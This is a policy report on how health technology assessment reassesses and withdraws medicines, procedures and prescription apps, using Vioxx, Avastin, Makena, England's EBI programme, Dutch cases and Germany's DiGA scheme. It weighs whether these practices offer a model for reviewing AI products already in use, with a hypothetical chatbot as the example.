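# Reassessing and withdrawing AI products already in use: how far health technology assessment offers a model

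## What health technology assessment does, and how disinvestment differs from a recall

Health technology assessment (HTA) is how health systems judge whether a drug, device or procedure is worth using and paying for. Most assessments take place around the time a technology is introduced, but HTA bodies sometimes reassess one that doctors have used for years and advise the health system to use less of it or stop paying for it. Some AI products also have harms that emerge only in use, so this kind of reassessment is an obvious candidate for a model, though it is much less clear whether it is a good one.

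In a hypothetical case, a company runs a general-purpose chatbot that many millions of people use for homework, letters, code and companionship. Psychiatrists begin to report patients who got worse over months of long conversations with it. Most users seem fine, and many say it helps. Nobody knows how many people it has harmed, or whether those people would have fallen ill anyway. Who should review the product, and may the reviewer order a warning, an age limit, a pause, or an end to sales? Health systems regularly face similar questions about medicines, and they divide the work among institutions with different powers.

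### Who advises, who pays and who permits

*The new definition of health technology assessment* (O’Rourke, Oortwijn and Schuller, 2020) traces the field to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which published its first HTA report in 1976. For most of the time since then, the field used several definitions at once. A joint group of the main international HTA networks, with the World Health Organization observing, developed the definition now shared across the field. It describes HTA as a multidisciplinary process that uses explicit methods to determine "the value of a ...". HTA aims to guide decisions that make health systems fairer, more efficient and better.

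"Health technology" here includes tests, vaccines, surgical procedures and even ways of organising care. "Value" covers the intended and unintended consequences of using a technology compared with existing alternatives, so it includes safety, cost, ethics and law as well as clinical effect. The group received 172 responses when it put a draft out for comment, and opinions on the word "value" diverged widely. The HTA Glossary's entry on *health technology assessment* gives the agreed text, with a note that HTA can apply at any point from before a product reaches the market through to disinvestment. Disinvestment is therefore part of HTA by definition, even if it is a small part of what most HTA bodies do.

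Many HTA bodies compare treatments for different diseases by measuring their benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, or two years at half of full health. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, England's HTA body NICE divides a treatment's extra cost by the extra QALYs it yields and compares the result with a threshold, which has been £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY since April 2026.

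EUPATI's *Key differences between regulatory and HTA decisions*, a training document for patients, distinguishes HTA bodies from regulators. A regulator decides whether a company may sell a product, based on whether it does more good than harm for a defined group of patients. An HTA body assesses whether the product offers a useful benefit over the current standard of care, and whether that benefit justifies the cost. The payer, a public health service or an insurer, then decides what to fund.

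In the European Union, these roles stay separate even where the institutions cooperate. EMA's *Health technology assessment bodies*, from the European Medicines Agency, describes joint clinical assessments under an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025, but member states still decide on use, price and reimbursement. But the line between advice and decision can be thin, as in England, where NICE's recommendations settle which treatments the health service will fund.

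### Assessing the same technology more than once

In an ordinary assessment, the HTA body reviews the evidence available on a given date, gives its advice and moves on to the next item, while new trials appear and doctors find new uses for the product. In 2024 a task force of Health Technology Assessment International (HTAi), the field's professional society, published a working definition of a more continuous approach, called lifecycle HTA. It defines lifecycle HTA as a systematic process in which HTA activities follow a planned sequence, to inform decisions where the evidence, the technology or the setting could change enough to matter. The planning distinguishes it from simply doing another assessment. Different organisations often scan for new products, carry out the first assessment, monitor and reassess without coordinating, and lifecycle HTA is meant to connect these activities.

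The task force did not want this for everything, because HTA bodies already worry about the resources it would take. It picked out four situations in which the extra work might pay for itself:

- The evidence is thin at the first review. With a gene therapy, for example, nobody can know for years how long the effect lasts.
- The maker keeps modifying the technology. The task force's extreme example is AI in health care, which may change constantly.
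- Results depend on experience. Surgeons improve with a robot, or doctors start giving a cancer drug to patients at an earlier stage of disease than the trials covered.
- The setting changes, either because the technology disrupts the way a service works or because the service changes around it.

The chatbot in the invented case would fit all four. But the task force was writing about health technologies, and its remark about AI concerns only health AI.

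One of its ideas, deciding in advance what would make a new assessment worthwhile, carries over to software fairly easily. For a surgical robot, the criterion might be a software upgrade that changes effectiveness or safety so much that the original decision may no longer hold. Smaller upgrades would go through without a fresh review. An event or measurement that is named in advance and requires someone to reassess when it occurs is a review trigger. The task force set no general threshold for how large a change must be, which leaves the hardest part unsettled. It wanted the people involved to decide that case by case through deliberation, which is sensible.

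### Six decisions that are easy to confuse

Reassessment is a structured, evidence-based review of a technology already in use. Its possible results include wider use, no change, reduced use and disinvestment, according to *Translation of health technology reassessment and its outputs of disinvestment* (Esmail, Ibargoyen-Roteta and colleagues, 2025). *Health technology reassessment in the Brazilian public health system* (Pereira, Barreto and Neves, 2019) examined 47 technologies that Brazil's HTA body had reassessed between 2012 and 2017. The most common request was to drop one indication (a condition for which the system provided the product). Requests to extend a product's use came second, ahead of requests to withdraw it from the public system.

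The HTA Glossary describes *disinvestment* as a deliberate and systematic reduction of funding for a technology of questionable or comparatively low value. Other decisions, such as a recall, concern the technology's supply and use, and different people can order them.

| Decision | What happens | Who can order it for a medicine or device |
|---|---|---|
| Reassessment | Reviewers examine a technology already in use, by a structured method | An HTA body, a payer or a health ministry |
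| Disinvestment | Funding for a technology of doubtful or comparatively low value shrinks or ends | The payer, often on an HTA body's advice |
| Restriction | The product stays available, but only for some users, uses, settings or functions | The regulator (approved uses), the payer (funded uses) or the maker |
| Suspension | Supply or use stops for a time, while someone gathers evidence or fixes a fault | The regulator or the maker |
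| Withdrawal | Further supply ends | The maker, or the regulator by revoking approval |
| Recall | The maker takes back, or disables, products that users already have | Usually the maker, often at the regulator's request; for some products the regulator |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has less power over recalls than the word suggests. Its *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements* (2010) states that the agency has no authority to order the recall of a human drug. It can request a recall, and if the company refuses or carries it out badly, the agency can go to court to have the goods seized or to stop the company from distributing more. It can order the removal of medical devices. The FDA also uses "recall" for correcting a product that stays with its owner, which for software might mean an ordinary update.

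After a disinvestment, by contrast, nobody collects the product. It is still legal and on sale, and a patient with enough money can keep buying it.

### Rofecoxib and bevacizumab

Rofecoxib was an arthritis drug that the American company Merck sold as Vioxx. The FDA approved it in 1999, and by 2003 its worldwide sales had reached $2.5 billion a year. Merck withdrew it everywhere on 30 September 2004 because of APPROVe, a three-year trial testing whether rofecoxib could keep bowel polyps from growing back. Patients who took the drug for a long time had twice the heart attack risk of patients on placebo, and the trial stopped two months early.

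No regulator ordered Merck to withdraw Vioxx. The company's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, said that it could probably have kept selling the drug with new labelling, but that he chose to withdraw it because the data raised questions and patients had other treatments, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. European regulators met the company to discuss the data some days after the announcement, according to EMA's *European Medicines Agency statement following withdrawal of Vioxx (rofecoxib)*. Merck also offered to reimburse patients for tablets they still had (PBS, 2004), which makes the case slightly more like a recall. It does not resemble disinvestment, because the maker withdrew the drug itself and did so over heart risk.

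Bevacizumab, sold by Genentech as Avastin, is a messier but more instructive case. The drug hinders the growth of the blood vessels that feed tumours. The FDA had already approved it for other cancers when, in February 2008, it granted accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug on promising early evidence, on the condition that it confirms the benefit in further trials.

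*Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits* (Vitry, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) describes what followed. The FDA's advisory committee had voted five to four against approval. The main evidence for the drug was one trial of 722 women, in which adding bevacizumab to chemotherapy delayed the growth of the cancer by a median of 5.5 months, with no clear gain in length of life. In two further trials, the delay was only 0.9 to 2.9 months, depending on the trial and the accompanying chemotherapy, and again the women did not live detectably longer. None of the trials found an improvement in quality of life. Across the three trials combined, 37% of patients on bevacizumab had a severe, life-threatening or fatal adverse event, compared with 23% of those on chemotherapy alone.

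In July 2010 the committee voted twelve to one for revoking the approval, and in June 2011, after a public hearing, it voted six to nothing for the same. The FDA revoked the approval on 18 November 2011. According to the official chronology in FDA (2012), Genentech had submitted the disappointing results on 16 November 2009. The conditional approval thus remained in force for two years after its condition had failed, because it did not lapse automatically and the agency had to end it through a contested procedure.

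Even then the drug stayed on the market. FDA's *Avastin (bevacizumab) Information* (2010) had stated that its approvals for colon, lung, kidney and brain cancer would stand whatever happened. In the table's terms, the FDA had imposed a restriction. Doctors in the United States may also prescribe a marketed drug "off-label", for uses the regulator has not approved. Whether a woman with breast cancer could still get the drug, at about $88,000 a year, therefore depended largely on who was paying.

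Payers responded differently to the decision. Medicare, the largest public insurer in the United States, kept paying for the drug. On the day of the decision it had "no immediate plans to change coverage policies", according to MPR News' *FDA revokes approval of Avastin for breast cancer* (2011). Medicare had little choice because, as The New York Times' *F.D.A. Revokes Approval of Avastin as Breast Cancer Drug* explains, it must cover off-label cancer drugs that appear in certain reference works, including one from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of cancer centres. The NCCN's breast cancer panel had just voted 24 to 0, with one abstention, to keep recommending bevacizumab. Vitry and colleagues note that nine of the panel's 27 members received financial support from Genentech, though nobody knows whether that affected the vote.

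The private insurer UnitedHealthcare had tied its coverage to the same reference work. Its head of oncology, Lee Newcomer, told The ASCO Post in *Bevacizumab Breast Cancer Indication Rescinded* that as an oncologist he thought the drug's toxicity outweighed its gains and would not use it for breast cancer, but as a payer he would cover it. Other insurers had stopped covering it before the FDA's final ruling. California Healthline's *Blue Shield of California To End Coverage of Avastin for Breast Cancer* names that company and, citing Genentech, three more: Regence, Excellus and Dakotacare. Regulators in several other countries left their approvals in place.

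The regulator restricted the drug but the biggest payer did not disinvest. Even so, doctors used it much less. Vitry and colleagues cite a study of 122 American cancer practices in which use for breast cancer fell by 37% between May and November 2010, and had fallen by 63% just before the formal revocation. No change in guidelines or insurance coverage explains the drop. Doctors seem to have responded to the trials and the committee's vote, well before any binding decision.

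### Advice about money, orders about harm

An HTA body had no decisive role in either story, and that is fairly typical where a product leaves the market. HTA bodies mostly advise on funding. They do not remove products, and even over funding their reach is limited. Esmail, Hanson and colleagues (2018), in *Knowledge translation and health technology reassessment*, cite a survey of 16 organisations with reassessment programmes: 54% could advise on the decision, and fewer than 5% could carry it out themselves. (Five per cent of 16 is less than one organisation, so the percentages must have some other base. They are good for a rough impression and no more.)

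The chatbot's users pay a subscription or nothing at all, and no health service funds their use, so an adviser has no spending to redirect. When a school authority or a government department buys an AI product for other people to use, it acts much like a payer, and advice to stop buying could have an effect. For everyone else, the model has to work through something other than funding.

HTA bodies and safety regulators also tend to act on different grounds. Disinvestment usually targets low-value treatments, which do little for most of the patients who get them and use money that could do more elsewhere, while safety regulators usually target harm. These grounds call for different speeds and standards of proof. At the HTAi Policy Forum in San Francisco in January 2012, leaders of HTA bodies, payers and drug companies discussed disinvestment and found that a decision to drop something often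 needs stronger evidence than other decisions about technology. Patients and doctors resent losing a treatment they already have more than being refused a new one that is just as good. An authority that suspects a product of causing heart attacks cannot reasonably wait for everyone to accept its withdrawal.

The chatbot is suspected of causing harm, so its closest parallel in health care is drug safety. HTA is still relevant because harm alone seldom settles whether a product should be withdrawn. When FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg announced the bevacizumab decision, she said that there was "no benefit to breast cancer patients that would justify its risks", according to KFF Health News' *FDA Pulls Approval Of Avastin For Breast Cancer*. She was judging both low value and harm, since the same side effects would have been tolerable in a drug that lengthened life. Gilmartin also made a comparison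 when he pointed to the alternatives to rofecoxib. A product that helps many people and harms some needs this kind of comparison, and HTA bodies have more practice at making it explicit than anyone else. HTA can mostly offer AI governance a way of reaching a judgement, and the power to enforce that judgement has to come from elsewhere.

### An objection to the word "disinvestment"

Many of those at the 2012 forum thought the term "disinvestment" was harmful. It suggests that a technology will disappear completely, when it is often sensible to keep it for the patients who benefit. It also suggests that money will leave the health system, when the aim may be to spend it on something better, so patients and doctors resist. The forum preferred "optimisation", a process with three steps: assess or reassess the technology, decide on its best use, and put the decision into effect.

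This is a fair description of the work. The Brazilian requests, which involve single indications and extensions of use, look far more like optimisation than wholesale removal. The forum also noted that health systems contain fewer candidates for total removal than some policy makers assume. But the word "optimisation" can obscure the fact that somebody may lose a product they want. The older term, which remains in the HTA Glossary, makes that clearer. The warning is still relevant to AI, because a review that the public sees as a hunt for products to ban will meet resistance before it produces any findings.

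### The argument for transfer

The case for extending the practice to AI products in general, inside and outside health care, can be made with six premises, some more secure than others. If all six hold, regularly reassessing AI products in use, with the option of restricting or withdrawing them, should leave people better off.

1. Reassessment leads to real changes in use. Bevacizumab is encouraging here, but it was a famous fight over a single drug, and the general record of disinvestment is a separate matter.
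2. Reviewers can identify the AI product. A rofecoxib tablet from 2004 contained the same molecule as one from 1999. A chatbot can keep its name while the company replaces the model, the instructions and the safeguards behind it.
3. Reviewers can detect the product's harms and attribute them to it. With rofecoxib, the evidence that moved Merck came five years after approval, from a placebo-controlled trial of something else. Heart attacks are common, so individual reports could never have proved much, and the same goes for mental illness among millions of chatbot users.
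4. There is an agreed rule for comparing benefit and harm. HTA bodies have the QALY and, in a few countries, an explicit threshold. Experts still disagreed over whether a delay in tumour growth is worth serious side effects when life gets no longer. AI products have no common unit at all.
5. Someone has the power to act. American institutions had plenty of power over bevacizumab, but they held it in pieces, and Medicare's rules kept money flowing to a use that the FDA had just rejected. Legal powers over AI products are a question of their own.
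6. Removal does not do more harm than it prevents. Around 17,000 women were taking bevacizumab for breast cancer when the FDA moved to revoke the approval, and one of them accused the committee of "killing 17,000 women with one vote". The trials give little reason to think she was right. People who have come to depend on a chatbot might have a better case, particularly if what they turn to next is worse.

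## How often health systems succeed in dropping technologies already in use

The argument for using health technology assessment as a model for AI products assumes that reassessment changes what people use. The case of bevacizumab only partly supports this, because American doctors cut back on the drug before any authority had made a binding decision. More broadly, some organised attempts to drop a treatment work, many make no measurable difference, and for most treatments nobody seems to try.

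### From candidate to changed practice

Seo, Park and Lee (2016), in *A systematic review on current status of health technology reassessment*, compared reassessment in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Spain and found much the same sequence of steps in each. First, someone identifies a candidate, usually because of a new trial, a conflict between guidelines and what doctors do, or an operation that is far more common in one region than in the next. Candidates outnumber reviewers, so the next step is to rank the candidates, with costly treatments that have a small benefit and a decent alternative near the top. The HTA agency in Galicia, Spain, built a web tool that compares up to 50 technologies on ten weighted criteria, according to Calabrò, La Torre and colleagues (2018), in *Disinvestment in healthcare*.

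The assessment uses the methods of an ordinary HTA, but the evidence is harder to get. Seo and colleagues observe that, to overcome resistance, reviewers need to show convincingly that removing a treatment does no harm or does some good. Few companies will pay for a trial that could end sales of their own product, so reviewers often have to use routine hospital data instead. The decision that follows can take more forms than a plain yes or no. GuNFT, a Basque guideline for stopping funding, offers eight possible verdicts, several of them open to revision. Someone then has to carry out the decision, by changing payment rules or persuading doctors, and someone has to check that use has fallen.

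Methods for the middle of this sequence exist and look reasonable, but most of the trouble comes at the beginning and the end. Soril, Elshaug and colleagues (2022), in *Developing a How-to-Guide for Health Technology Reassessment*, point out that few standard or mandatory processes exist for checking whether a technology still gives good value once a health system has adopted it. Cadeddu, Regazzi and colleagues (2023), in *The added value of applying a disinvestment approach*, cite three reasons why HTA bodies rarely start reassessing: the number of existing treatments is enormous, new ones keep arriving and take up the staff, and there is no uniform way to choose which existing ones to reassess. For the end of the sequence, Cadeddu and colleagues describe the Basque guideline as the only one of its kind available, and say that data on its use are scarce and come mainly from individual hospitals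 and facilities.

HTA bodies' own publications show the same imbalance. In July 2015 Calabrò and colleagues searched the websites of 62 European HTA organisations for the word "disinvestment". Of the 61 documents they retrieved, ten met their criteria. Eight described methods or frameworks, one was a session at a Scottish workshop, and one was classed as a "case study". This was NICE's database of "do not do" recommendations, which lists practices that doctors should stop or not use routinely, but is not a worked example of a health service withdrawing a treatment. A keyword search limited to documents in English and Italian will miss some material, particularly from agencies that dislike the word. Harris, Green and Elshaug (2017) report in *Sustainability in Health care by Allocating Resources Effectively (SHARE) 10* that researchers often blame the lack of success on a shortage of frameworks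 and tools, but Europe in 2015 seems to have had more frameworks than cases of their use.

### Two success rates that disagree

*A review of empirical analyses of disinvestment initiatives* (Chambers and colleagues, 2017) covers 18 evaluations of health systems' attempts to reduce the use of existing services. Seven reported success, eight reported failure, and three had mixed results because use fell for some services but not others. Use declined for 14 of the 37 services, or 38%.

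A later systematic review, *Effectiveness of strategies to reduce low-value care*, gives a much more encouraging figure. It looked at studies of "de-implementation" (getting doctors to do less of something) and found that 134 of them, or 83%, reduced the use of a service.

Both figures can be right, because the two reviews count different things. A de-implementation study typically tries to change one habit, such as ordering a needless scan, among the people who have it. A national disinvestment programme may do little more than publish a list. Six of the seven successes in the review by Chambers and colleagues included some effort to promote the change among the clinicians involved. In the larger review, strategies aimed at several groups at once succeeded more often than those aimed at one (92% against 79%). Publication bias may also account for some of the 83%, since a hospital that tried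 and failed to cut back on scans has little reason to write it up. Health systems can probably reduce the use of a treatment when someone works locally to change practice, but an official recommendation alone probably has little effect. England tested the effect of official recommendations alone on a national scale.

### England's Evidence-Based Interventions programme

In April 2019 NHS England and the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, which represents the country's specialist doctors, published guidance on 17 surgical procedures. Four, including keyhole surgery for arthritic knees, would no longer be routinely funded. Surgeons could offer the other 13, such as tonsillectomy, only to patients who met set criteria. The targets were to cut the first group to "near zero" and the second by about 65% within a year, which together would have meant roughly 128,000 fewer operations annually. The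 programme had stronger backing than most. The guidance was statutory, each local budget holder received its own target, a public dashboard tracked progress, and NHS England recommended paying hospitals nothing for the four discouraged procedures.

Glynn, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Did the evidence-based intervention (EBI) programme reduce inappropriate procedures, lessen unwarranted variation*, compared the trends in 17 procedures before and after the programme's guidance. They found no significant change in any of the trends, and regional differences in how often surgeons operated did not shrink.

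Most of these procedures had been in decline for years before the guidance, and they continued to decline after it. Tonsillectomies, for instance, had already fallen from 50 to 46 per 100,000 people in the year before the programme started. English hospitals carried out 433,159 of the procedures in the year before the guidance and 403,739 in the year after, a drop of nearly 7%. An official who had only those two totals could have announced in good faith that the programme had succeeded.

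Glynn and colleagues also cite an earlier controlled evaluation, which pooled 16 of the procedures and compared them with procedures that the programme had not yet targeted but later would. Volumes fell very slightly less in the targeted group, a difference equivalent to 16 operations a month across England. The programme had practically no effect, partly because local budget holders often already had their own restrictions, some of them tighter than the national ones.

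The programme's next round, in November 2020, was more successful. It added 31 tests and procedures, and Glynn, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *De-implementation of healthcare interventions post-COVID-19*, evaluated the 12 they could measure. They compared each one with a group of untargeted procedures that had followed a similar earlier trend, and they excluded the worst year of the pandemic. By February 2022, six of the 12 were significantly less common than their comparison groups predicted. Five of these were 20% to 57% below the predicted level, and the sixth, a knee operation, was less than 1% below. Four showed no clear difference, and two (removing kidney stones, and examining the stomach with a camera) were more common than predicted.

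The pandemic makes these results hard to interpret. Hospitals had stopped nearly all planned surgery, and most of the successful reductions were in treatments that never fully resumed, which is easier to achieve than stopping a treatment still in regular use. One success, prostate surgery, became a failure when the researchers used a different comparison group. The largest fall is more informative. Use of exercise ECGs, a treadmill test once used to screen for heart disease, dropped by 57%, and this was the only one of the 12 items with an unconditional instruction not to do it. The others had criteria specifying which patients qualified. An unconditional instruction is easier for doctors to follow and for auditors to check than a set of criteria.

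The other 19 of the 31 items that the health service told its doctors to cut back on went unevaluated. The routine data were not reliable or detailed enough to track the use of 13 of them, and no routine dataset captured the remaining six.

The English experience weakens the first premise but does not refute it, and it applies only partly to AI products. England had to change the behaviour of thousands of surgeons, each of whom could find a reason to treat the next patient as an exception. A provider that runs its AI product on its own servers can switch off a function for every user on the same day, and it usually has a log of how often people used it. A decision to withdraw a function should therefore be easier to carry out than in surgery, but it may be no easier to get someone to start the review and stand by its result.

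### Five Dutch attempts

Dutch policymakers have had to defend such results publicly. Everyone in the Netherlands must buy health insurance with the same basic package, and the health minister decides what stays in it, usually on the advice of the National Healthcare Institute. The system relies on doctors to drop outdated treatments on their own. When they don't, the minister can end funding for those treatments, a step researchers call active disinvestment.

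Rotteveel, Lambooij and colleagues (2021), in *What influences the outcome of active disinvestment processes in healthcare?*, found 34 treatments for which Dutch authorities had considered active disinvestment between 2007 and 2017. They chose five for their differing outcomes and held 37 interviews with people involved. The five were benzodiazepines (sedatives for anxiety and sleeplessness), drugs for Fabry disease, a programme to help people quit smoking, psychoanalytic therapy, and maternity care assistance. To protect the interviewees, they do not report which treatment had which outcome.

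| Outcome | What interviewees described |
|---|---|
| Funding ended | Policymakers seemed to favour it. Opponents found sympathy but no allies, and stigma made patients hard to organise. People already in treatment could finish it. |
| Funding partly ended | Health professionals thought it would help colleagues follow the guidelines. Patents had expired, so manufacturers had little reason to fight. |
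| Funding ended, then restored | Pressure from health professionals got the decision reversed. |
| Funding kept | Media attention was heavy and emotional. Officials did not want to cut off people after years of treatment. |
| Funding kept | Officials did not want the cut themselves. They heard the professionals out and looked beyond the formal criteria. |

The Dutch authorities have four formal criteria for the basic package: effectiveness, cost-effectiveness, necessity and feasibility. Two of the five treatments seemed to score much the same on all four, yet one lost its funding completely and the other kept it. Pressure predicted the outcome better than the criteria did, and treatments survived where health professionals pushed back hard and skilfully.

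Rotteveel and colleagues chose their cases for variety, so the cases can't be used to estimate a success rate. In both cases where a treatment stayed fully or partly disinvested, the patients were vulnerable and poorly organised. If a health system drops the treatments with the weakest defenders, some disinvestments will succeed, but their success may have little to do with the treatments' value.

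Fabry disease, which damages the kidneys and heart, and Pompe disease, which wastes the muscles, are rare inherited disorders. The drugs for them cost hundreds of thousands of euros a year for each patient. In the summer of 2012 the Dutch press obtained a draft recommendation to stop funding the Fabry drugs, and to stop funding the Pompe drug for most of the people taking it, because each QALY gained cost millions of euros. That is far above any threshold an HTA body has ever defended. Patients explained on television what the decision would mean for them, politicians backed away from the proposal, and funding continued. The health minister began negotiating lower prices with the manufacturers instead.

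The outcry led to a lower price, which was a sensible result because it made the drug better value without taking the drug from anyone. But the manufacturers came under pressure to lower the price only because someone had seriously proposed to stop paying.

### The reviews that NICE promised

NICE often used to state in its guidance on new treatments that it would review its recommendation after a set period. Such reviews were "relatively rarely undertaken", according to *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment* (Hill, Pulsford and colleagues, 2026), a report that NICE commissioned from its Decision Support Unit at the University of Sheffield. The researchers work closely with NICE, but the judgement is their own and NICE has not endorsed it. Although the report is about AI in health care, this passage concerns NICE's guidance on treatments in general.

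Hill and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that reviews had to compete with other work, and an old treatment that nobody is complaining about tends to get lower priority than a new one that a manufacturer and patients are waiting for. The second is that it was hard to tell when a review was due. New evidence on a treatment in use is often in patient registries or routine records that nobody analyses regularly. Someone has to do much of the analysis to find out whether there is anything new, and that effort is hard to justify when there may be nothing to find.

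A date in a document is therefore a poor trigger for review, because it doesn't require any named person to act and it arrives whether or not anything has changed. NICE has since been moving towards assessing technologies throughout their life cycle, which is meant to help, but Hill and colleagues think the underlying difficulty remains.

Failing to withdraw old treatments can harm patients as well as waste money. In a 2025 editorial, Esmail and colleagues describe a 16-year study of Brazilian patients with follicular lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Patients who received the drug rituximab survived longer than those on older chemotherapy, but thousands of people stayed on the older treatment because public access to rituximab was limited.

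### Why removal meets so much resistance

Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size, fits the resentment among patients and doctors that came up at the 2012 HTAi forum. Withdrawing a treatment is also politically difficult because the patients who lose it know who they are and journalists can interview them, while nobody yet knows which patients would benefit from the money saved.

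Habit and income also help keep technologies in use. A surgeon who has performed an operation for twenty years has seen many patients improve afterwards, including those who would have improved without it. Manufacturers with a live patent fight to keep their revenue, and one Dutch interviewee doubted that the partial cut in the table would have been possible if the makers had still held patents. Often, too, nobody is responsible for reassessment. In the Dutch interviews, people tended to keep to their formal roles. A health insurer explained that insurers now offered fewer opinions about what should be in the package because everyone had their own part to play.

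These causes would make removal harder than refusal even if the two were morally identical, and there is an argument that they are. Suppose two women have the same illness. One started a treatment in March, the other is due to start in May, and in April reviewers find that the treatment is not worth its cost. The benefit is equally small for both, so continuing to pay for the first woman while refusing the second looks like favouritism towards whoever started first, and the money comes out of somebody else's care.

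But the first woman, unlike the second, may have turned down an alternative in March or arranged her life around the treatment. Stopping can also do harm. People who have taken benzodiazepines for years, for example, can become seriously ill if they quit abruptly. And the state invited her to rely on the treatment. A Dutch policymaker gave this reason for letting patients finish their treatment, saying that a reliable government had, after all, started it.

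The people Rotteveel and colleagues interviewed in the Netherlands found disinvestment much more acceptable when it applied only to new patients, or only restricted funding. This is rough evidence that loss aversion among doctors and manufacturers doesn't fully explain the resistance, because doctors would still lose the option and manufacturers would still lose future sales if current patients were spared. A good part of the resistance seems to reflect a real claim by current patients. That claim supports giving them time to finish a course or switch to something else, but it gives no reason to keep enrolling new patients. It also weakens when the problem is harm, because current users are then the people at risk, and letting them continue for another year could be the worst option available. Users of AI products have protested in similar terms when a company retired a chatbot they were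 attached to.

### Deciding in advance what happens if the evidence fails

One way to avoid this problem is to settle the terms before anyone depends on the product. The Netherlands sometimes funds a promising treatment for a limited time, usually four years, while researchers collect the missing evidence. This can easily make withdrawal harder, because it gives the supplier early access to the market and creates a group of existing patients who would lose the treatment. Rotteveel and colleagues therefore recommend agreeing the criteria with everyone at the start and reversing the default, so that funding ends unless the treatment meets them. They admit that the difference may seem trivial. Germany applies this kind of default to provisionally listed health apps.

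American drug regulation had the opposite default, and Makena shows how much delay that can cause. Makena was a hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had one premature birth. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011, but the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women failed in 2019. About 11% of the women gave birth before 35 weeks whether they received the drug or a placebo, and the drug did not improve their babies' health.

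The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval in October 2020. The manufacturer, Covis, contested this and was entitled to a hearing, which took place two years later. The FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, and the agency ended the approval in April 2023, four years after the failed trial and about twice as long as bevacizumab had taken. Supporters of the drug had a reasonable argument, since no other approved medicine existed for these women and some doctors believed it might still help those at highest risk. But they never had to prove their case, because the burden of ending the approval lay with the FDA, and doctors could go on prescribing the injections during the dispute.

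## Software listed on trial and removed: Germany's prescription health apps

Germany's scheme for prescription health apps puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Since 2020, the country's statutory health insurers have paid for apps that doctors prescribe. An app can get a conditional listing, on trial, before anyone has shown that it works, but the funding ends if the manufacturer doesn't supply proof in time. By the end of 2025, about a third of the apps that had finished their trial had lost their funding.

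### From application to removal

A prescription app (German abbreviation DiGA) is medical software for a phone or browser that helps patients with a particular illness, such as tinnitus, back pain or depression. It must already carry the CE mark, which allows a company to sell a medical device in Europe. Insurers pay for it only after a separate procedure, which the national association of statutory insurers describes in its yearly report to parliament (GKV-Spitzenverband, 2026).

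The manufacturer applies to BfArM, the federal institute that regulates drugs and medical devices. BfArM has three months to check the app's data protection, technical quality, ease of use and evidence for a "positive effect on care". This effect can be a medical benefit or an improvement in how care works for patients. If the evidence is good enough, BfArM lists the app permanently.

A manufacturer that has not yet proved its app's effect can ask for a trial listing, unless the app belongs to the higher risk class IIb, which requires proof first. BVMed, the medical technology industry's association, points out that even a trial listing requires plausible signs of an effect, usually from data the company has collected.

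The trial normally lasts 12 months, and BfArM can extend it to 24 if the manufacturer applies and gives reasons. In the meantime, patients use the app as they would any other. The insurer issues an activation code, the patient enters it, and the manufacturer bills the insurer. The manufacturer must submit a comparative study by the deadline, and BfArM then either lists the app permanently or removes it from the directory.

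Removing an app from the directory is disinvestment, since the app keeps its CE mark and stays on sale. BfArM is a regulator, but here it acts as an HTA body, with the unusual advantage that its decisions bind every statutory insurer.

### What became of 74 apps

BfArM had listed 74 apps by 31 December 2025. Fourteen had proof at entry and 60 started on trial. Of those 60, 34 became permanent, 16 were removed and ten were still on trial. One in five of the 34 became permanent only with a narrower scope.

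Insurers and app makers summarise these results with different percentages. GKV-Spitzenverband, the insurers' association, reports that 22% of apps (16 of 74) have been removed. *DiGA-Report 2025* (Meskendahl and Bachmann), published by the app makers' association, reports that just under 70% of trials (34 of 50) succeeded. Oddly, the insurers' figure is more favourable to the apps, because it counts 14 that never went on trial and ten that had not finished. The better figure for judging the trial rule is the 32% of completed trials that ended in removal.

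Removals are also becoming more common. BfArM removed seven apps in 2025, the most in any year, and added six. The average trial took 20 months.

It is less clear how much the 34 successes prove. In a foreword to the app makers' report, BfArM's president, Karl Broich, writes that manufacturers of permanently listed apps have consistently submitted randomised trials. He also cites a 2025 systematic review of 23 studies on 21 apps, which found that the studies varied considerably in design, endpoints and duration, and concluded that readers should check the reported effects for bias. BfArM evidently enforces its standard, but that doesn't show the standard is high enough.

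### The 16 removals, one by one

According to GKV-Spitzenverband, all 16 apps were removed because they could not prove a benefit. BVMed saw a draft of the report in March 2026 and asked the insurers to delete or reword that passage. It blamed the removals on requirements that were partly opaque or very high, a gap between BfArM's published guide and its practice, and a shortage of doctors with time to run studies. The insurers softened some of their language before publication ("extremely" inflated prices became "markedly" inflated ones) but kept the claim about the 16 apps.

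The table combines GKV-Spitzenverband's spending figures with the listing dates in Meskendahl and Bachmann. The last column is each app's first-year spending divided by its highest price, so it gives only a rough idea of how many patients activated the app.

| App | Area | First listed | Struck off | First-year spending | Activations, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-sense Migräne | Migraine | Dec 2020 | Before 2025 | €1.67m | 7,600 |
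| Rehappy | Circulation, nervous system | Dec 2020 | Before 2025 | €0.04m | 90 |
| Mika | Cancer | Mar 2021 | Within 12 months | €0.45m | 900 |
| CANKADO | Cancer | May 2021 | Before 2025 | €0.01m | 20 |
| Selfapy (panic) | Panic disorder | Jun 2021 | Before 2025 | €0.49m | 900 |
| ESYSTA | Diabetes | Jul 2021 | Before 2025 | €0.01m | 40 |
| optimune | Cancer | Jul 2022 | Before 2025 | €0.26m | 270 |
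| re.flex | Muscles and joints | Sep 2022 | Before 2025 | €0.20m | 260 |
| Kaia COPD | Lung disease | Dec 2022 | Before 2025 | €0.50m | 1,200 |
| Selfapy (pain) | Chronic pain | Apr 2023 | 2025 | €0.18m | 330 |
| mebix | Metabolism | Jul 2023 | 2025 | €0.36m | 720 |
| orthopy | Knee injuries | Sep 2023 | 2025 | €2.06m | 4,200 |
| actensio | Heart and circulation | Dec 2023 | 2025 | €0.77m | 1,300 |
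| Vantis | Heart disease | Jan 2024 | 2025 | €0.37m | 620 |
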